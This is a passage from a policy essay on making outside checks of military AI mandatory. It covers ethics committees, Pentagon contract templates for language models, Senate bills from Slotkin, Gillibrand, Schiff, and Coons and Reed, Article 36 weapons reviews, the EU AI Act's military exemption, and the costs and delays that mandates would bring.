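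The charge is too broad, though, because some ethics bodies have influenced decisions and policy. MODREC can keep an experiment from starting. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras on its ethics board's advice. The British panel helped to write the principles that JSP 936 now puts into practice. Taddeo would like a much stronger body, but still thought the panel was better than leaving ethics to practitioners, who tend to reduce ethics to safety or security.

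An ethics committee can be useful to the organisation it advises without providing evidence to anyone else. Officials may change a policy after hearing a good objection in private, and the public may never know. A buyer or a member of parliament cannot use that private conversation to verify anything. It becomes a problem when the organisation offers the conversation as proof, much as the Nimrod team took comfort from an adviser who had not read the reports.

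The number of refusals alone is a poor measure of whether an ethics committee influences projects. A committee that has never refused anything may be timid, or project teams may fix the obvious problems in advance because they know it will ask about them. A list of the changes teams made between first submission and final approval is better evidence. If teams have never changed anything, the committee probably has no real effect.

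Giving every committee a veto would not solve the problem either. Members whom the chief executive can dismiss will use a veto sparingly. A slow veto could also keep a useful system from troops who need it, and ministers have a fair claim to the final decision about weapons because voters can remove them. An advisory committee can be informative if the people who overrule it have to do so openly. That is the best idea in Turner's framework, although it would have worked better if the company had also had to disclose those decisions to people outside it.

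### When "reviewed by an ethics committee" would be informative

The phrase would tell a buyer something useful if the supplier or ministry also published the following, with only the operational details removed:

- The members' names, who appointed them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and their ties to the supplier and the customer.
- The system, version and use that they reviewed, and the date, which should fall before the decision to buy or deploy.
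- The evidence they read, and which parts of it somebody other than the developer had checked.
- Their decision in their own words, with the votes, any dissent and any conditions.
- What they could have done if they had objected, and how often in the past their objections led to a change, a refusal or an overruling.
- Who checks that the conditions still hold, and which changes to the system or its use would send it back to the committee.
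- A written promise that members who resign may say why.

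## Laws and purchasing rules that could require outside checks

Suppliers and ministries can mostly choose whether to publish details about their ethics committees, and auditors mostly see what a developer is willing to show them. Buyers could demand more through contracts, legislatures could do so by law, and governments can also bind themselves by treaty. All of them already make some demands about military AI, but very few involve an outsider.

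### The Pentagon's contract templates

In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording for contracts that involve large language models, to implement President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Models must be "truth-seeking", which means putting factual accuracy first and indicating uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality", which means not slanting answers towards an ideology. John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told officials that compliance with the order was mandatory, MeriTalk reports.

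Suppliers may have to provide an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that seem to break the principles. Depending on the use and its risk, officials can also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. If the Pentagon notifies a supplier in writing of an apparent violation, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Officials are to treat these terms as material requirements of the contract, which gives the Pentagon grounds to act against a supplier that does not fix a problem.

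This shows that the largest buyer of military AI thinks it can make suppliers describe their evaluations and explain a bad answer within three weeks, although none of it was meant to check whether a system is safe. The Pentagon could use nearly the same clause for the hypothetical targeting assistant. The supplier would hand over its red-team logs for each version, and an officer who saw the assistant propose a hospital as a target could trigger a formal notice. The templates also extend to subcontractors, which would help where a contractor builds on another company's model.

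A safety clause would need to avoid two gaps in the templates. Each part of the Pentagon can adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase, so an office in a hurry could require very little. The templates also cover only language models, so the Army could buy an image recogniser without them, although the White House budget office has asked agencies to consider similar terms for other kinds of AI.

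This is a second-party check because all the evidence goes to the buyer. Only the Pentagon can send a notice or read the reply, and it decides what counts as neutral. For a third-party check, the contract would have to name an outside assessor, give that assessor the same documents, and let the assessor report to someone other than the purchasing office.

### Three Senate bills

A buyer can drop a contract term it no longer wants, but a law can bind the buyer too. In 2026, three Democratic senators introduced separate bills on the Pentagon's use of AI. The bills differ in how far they would create a check by someone who works for neither the Pentagon nor the supplier.

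| | AI Guardrails Act | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and date | Elissa Slotkin, March 17 | Kirsten Gillibrand, June 2 | Adam Schiff, June 8 |
| Who approves a system | The Secretary of Defense, when waiving a ban | An Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Two Under Secretaries and the Vice Chairman, jointly |
| Who tests it | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, under plans that DOT&E approves |
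| What Congress receives | Notice within five days of a waiver, with test results | Usually 15 days' notice before first use, with a summary of the tests | Reports twice a year, including a list of fielded systems that do not comply |
| Must Congress approve anything? | No | Yes, most weapons that choose their own targets | No |

Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from tracking people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and from using lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that the weapon is no more likely to do something its commander did not intend than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions.

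That is the most testable standard in the three bills. Suppose trained operators attack the wrong thing once in 200 engagements. By the rule of three, the Pentagon would need about 600 realistic trials without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the weapon is no worse. It would need more if the weapon made any mistakes. Somebody would first have to measure the operators' error rate, which may be as much work. The bill does not set a level of confidence, so the Pentagon might claim to have met the standard after 50 clean trials, although that result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent.

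Congress would at least receive the results, in an unclassified notice that may have a classified annex, but those results would come from the department that wanted the waiver. The Secretary would need a waiver only if the weapon lacked "appropriate" human judgement, and he would be the first to decide whether it did.

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* covers more kinds of software. It classes AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence", so it would apply to the invented assistant, which Directive 3000.09 would probably exempt from senior review. Before anyone used the assistant in operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested it realistically, completed a legal review, recorded its known failure modes and set up auditable logs.

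The Armed Services committees would normally receive notice 15 days before deployment, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances, but only for the first deployment of a category of application. If the Pentagon treated all target recommendation software as one category, it could tell Congress about the first supplier's assistant and then field five more without further notice.

The bill is much stricter about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It would ban most of them, with exceptions such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. Before the Secretary could field any other kind, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. A committee could hold the resolution for only 20 days, the Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours, and nobody could amend it. Permission would lapse after three years.

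Members of Congress are independent of both commanders and suppliers, so this is the clearest outside check in the three bills. But they would be deciding whether to permit the weapon, not finding out whether it works. The Secretary's request would have to include a statement of military need, the limits on the weapon's use, a legal opinion, a plan to reduce risks and an account of the human judgement involved. It would not have to include test results. Members could ask for them anyway, but it would be simpler to require DOT&E's report with every request.

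Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) has the most detailed rules on testing. AI-enabled weapons would need realistic operational tests regardless of how the Pentagon bought them, which would close the fast-track gap GAO identified. DOT&E would approve the test plans and keep a central record of incidents and failures. The Pentagon's AI office would have to turn the department's ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements" and tell testers to red-team weapons under realistic conditions. A material change to a weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets would require a new review, as would a change in the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

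The bill also requires records of target selection and operator actions that are detailed enough for someone to review an attack afterwards. But only Pentagon personnel with the necessary clearance would have a right to audit the technology. DOT&E would be the most independent of these auditors, and the bill would give it much more work without restoring the posts it lost in 2025.

Some of the exemptions are wide. Weapon systems that attack only targets a person has selected would be exempt from the senior reviews, as they are under the present directive. A system whose sole purpose is to identify possible targets would also be exempt from most of the design rules, though apparently not from the testing rules. If the US Army bought the British vehicle detector, the system might therefore be properly tested without any senior official having to read the results.

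The drafting is also unclear about whether a non-compliant weapon must be withdrawn. One section requires the Secretary to stop using any existing system immediately if he can't attest that it complies. But the plan he must then send to Congress has to include a justification, "if any", for continuing to use it, and another section requires twice-yearly reports on non-compliant systems that remain in the field. A Secretary who wanted to keep a weapon could cite either of these provisions.

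The HALO Act's whistleblower section could be the most useful part for outsiders. People who develop, assess or use military AI could report concerns confidentially to oversight officials, and the protections would have to follow an existing law that covers contractors' employees. An engineer stationed at a combatant command could then report to someone other than the officials who approved the use. Unfortunately, the bill also says that confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct". This presumably means that people can't use confidentiality to conceal their own wrongdoing, but a nervous engineer could read it as removing protection from the most serious reports.

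### Checking each target instead of the supplier

In July a bipartisan group of House members proposed a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement would last for five years after the bill became law and would not apply to missile defence.

Having an officer check each proposed target against another source would catch some errors that no test of the assistant had revealed, even if the supplier refused to share its logs. How many it caught would depend on the source. If the assistant proposed a school because an old database listed the building as a barracks, an officer who looked in the same database would confirm the mistake. A recent photograph or a call to someone nearby would be a much better check. Armies buy these systems for speed,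 and the checks would be hard to sustain at that speed. At ten minutes a target, an officer could check about 70 in a 12-hour shift, so a commander with 1,000 proposed targets a day would need about 14 such shifts.

The officers would still be in the chain of command, but if they recorded every target they rejected, an inspector could later calculate how often the assistant was wrong in real operations. No supplier can currently measure that error rate on a classified network.

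### The defence authorisation bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so senators with smaller bills try to add their text to it. Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced her bill and planned to offer parts of it as amendments, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

The AI section of the fiscal year 2027 version, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10, would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing. DOT&E would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon would keep records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) also reports that the Pentagon's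 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. If both proposals took effect, the office would have a new legal duty and much less money to carry it out.

Republicans accepted the AI section into the base text, the draft the committee starts from. Slotkin, quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, took this as evidence of bipartisan agreement on "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits". Agreement was possible partly because the text also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

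Liang reports that the section largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would have the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering carry out the main reviews and consult the Vice Chairman before a system goes into the field. This arrangement is weaker than the HALO Act's panel of three because the Under Secretary also develops new technology.

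Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If the Pentagon treated every new release of a language model as a similar variant, one review could cover a dozen models over that period, the last of which might behave quite differently from the first. The bill separately requires tests after changes, to check that critical safety features have not got worse, but DOT&E would decide how much testing was needed.

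Coons and Reed also included an outside veto. The Secretary could exempt a weapon that no person continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would fail if any one of them objected within 30 days. A single committee can object far more easily than Congress can pass a resolution. But the exemption would stand if no committee objected, whereas Gillibrand's bill keeps the weapon out of service without a response.

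The veto may not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision without passing new legislation. A single committee's objection looks even more vulnerable. Gillibrand's resolution avoids the problem because it would take effect only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it or Congress overrode a presidential veto.

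The House passed its version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. It would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would only require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, which would leave the department far more discretion than the Senate version. The version that left committee also contained a framework for getting AI models onto Pentagon platforms faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

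The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, a draft of part of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, would have the Pentagon keep a register of test facilities that includes universities, non-profits and companies. The register could help outside assessors by making them easier for buyers to find, but it would not require anyone to use them.

The Senate has not passed its version. On July 14 Democrats blocked debate on it, largely because of the Iran war and the size of the budget. On December 3 Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a large government funding package that might include the authorisation bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that negotiations were continuing and the text might come out over the weekend. No agreed text was public by December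 5, so it was unclear whether the Senate's AI section had survived.

If the package fails, all of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That would make the stricter bills more likely to pass, although President Trump could still veto them. The new committee chairs could also demand contracts and test reports from the Pentagon without passing a law.

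### Legal reviews of new weapons

Most countries must already check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a government that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, and although the United States is not, Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

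Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For a new rifle bullet, lawyers can answer these questions largely from the design and a few tests. For a weapon guided by AI, the answer to the last question depends on how often it selects the wrong target, and in what conditions. The lawyers must get those figures from testers. If the Army filmed all its test footage in June, neither the legal review nor the safety case will cover how the weapon performs at other times of year.

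The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon. In Britain, they are military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence. The protocol does not require governments to publish their conclusions, and they rarely do. No international inspector checks those conclusions. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular review procedure. An outsider usually can't find out whether a review took place or what evidence the lawyers saw.

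It is also unclear how much military software the duty covers. A drone that selects and attacks vehicles is plainly a weapon, but a program that draws boxes on a video is harder to classify, because its output goes through an analyst and a targeting team before any strike. A government could reasonably argue that the program is just a tool for viewing images. But if analysts confirm nearly all the boxes, the program in effect chooses the targets, and there is a good case for reviewing it together with the way people use it.

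Lawyers have an even harder problem with systems that change after the review. A bomb they approved in 2010 will have changed little since, but an update might raise the share of civilian vehicles that the vehicle detector wrongly boxes from 1 per cent at review to 4 per cent, without anyone having bought a "new" weapon. A significant modification should prompt another review, but the protocol gives no threshold for what counts as significant. The HALO Act's list of changes would be a reasonable starting point for one.

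Lawyers could also attach limits to their approval. They might accept the detector for daylight use over farmland, provided it wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and is retested after every update. Engineers could then install minor updates without consulting a lawyer, but a result of 4 per cent would send the detector back for review. By contrast, the Coons and Reed bill would let the Under Secretary waive an updated legal review for more than a year during a conflict, when a fault in the system would do the most harm.

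### Europe's exclusion and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment of some high-risk civilian systems, but it exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The EU treaties make national governments responsible for their own security, and those governments did not want the EU to inspect their weapons.

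Because of the word "exclusively", if a supplier sold the same image recogniser to an army and to a city's traffic department, the civilian version would still fall under the act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A European defence ministry that buys such a model could ask the developer for the same evidence, but the evidence would cover only the civilian version.

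Apart from these laws, governments have made only promises. In February 2026 they met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its closing document calls for risk assessments, robust testing, training for operators and human responsibility for the use of force. It also encourages governments to share information about their oversight arrangements where national security allows. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Britain, France and Germany but not the United States or China.

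The document is not binding, and a government could follow all of it without allowing any outside assessment. Still, a member of the British parliament can now ask ministers what information about oversight they have shared, and with whom. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has produced a framework for industry. The institute can't compel suppliers to follow it, but a ministry could by making the relevant parts a condition of sale.

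### The case against mandates

Delay is the most serious objection, because soldiers and civilians can die while a useful system waits for approval. Suppose the targeting assistant works well and would prevent two wrongful civilian deaths a month. A three-month check would delay its use and lead to six deaths it could have prevented. But suppose instead that it has a hidden fault that would cause ten extra deaths a month, and that the army would take six months to notice. A check that found the fault would save 60 lives. On those figures, checking saves lives on average if the chance of such a fault is above one in 11 (about 9 per cent).

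The figures are invented, but they illustrate what is in dispute. Given DOT&E's results in 2025, a serious hidden fault in new military equipment is plausible, even if most such faults would not kill civilians. In a program that drafts supply requests, a fault would do little harm, so a three-month wait would be pointless. A sensible mandate would therefore depend on how much a system could harm people. It could also let a commander field a system urgently and have it checked afterwards, just as Gillibrand's bill allows Congress to be notified after the fact.

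Frequent updates make the problem worse. If every new version needed a two-month review and the supplier released one every two months, the brigade would always be a version behind. Lighter tests for small updates would avoid most of this delay, but someone has to decide which updates are small, and both the supplier and the buyer would usually prefer to classify every update that way.

Opponents also point to rivals that accept no such rules. China did not endorse the REAIM document, and an army that waits for an assessor may face one that doesn't. This objection is strongest when forces must respond within seconds, and the three bills that deal with this in detail, from Gillibrand, Schiff, and Coons and Reed, all make exceptions for defence against fast incoming attacks. The objection is much weaker against inspecting logs afterwards. A rival that skips the checks will also field some systems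 that don't work, even though it fields them sooner. Sen. Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of her bill, argues that the armed forces should move faster to adopt AI that they have verified and validated.

Reports to Congress could also leak. The HALO Act's reports would go to six congressional committees, and a list of every fielded system that fails the rules would be very valuable to an enemy. Congress already handles comparable secrets, but a law could reduce the risk by sending the full list to fewer people and only the totals to the rest.

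The cost of audits could also drive out small suppliers. An audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, which would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to the price of a $20 million targeting assistant, but 30 to 60 per cent to a start-up's $1 million contract. Exempting cheap systems would be a mistake, since a cheap program can propose the wrong building as a target as easily as an expensive one. It would be better for a separate public body to pay for the checks on dangerous systems.

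A law can require more checks than the available security-cleared assessors can carry out. If every supplier needed a certificate, many would get one without a careful check, as the Nimrod team did. Legislators could start with the few systems that propose or choose human targets, and extend the requirement as more assessors qualify.
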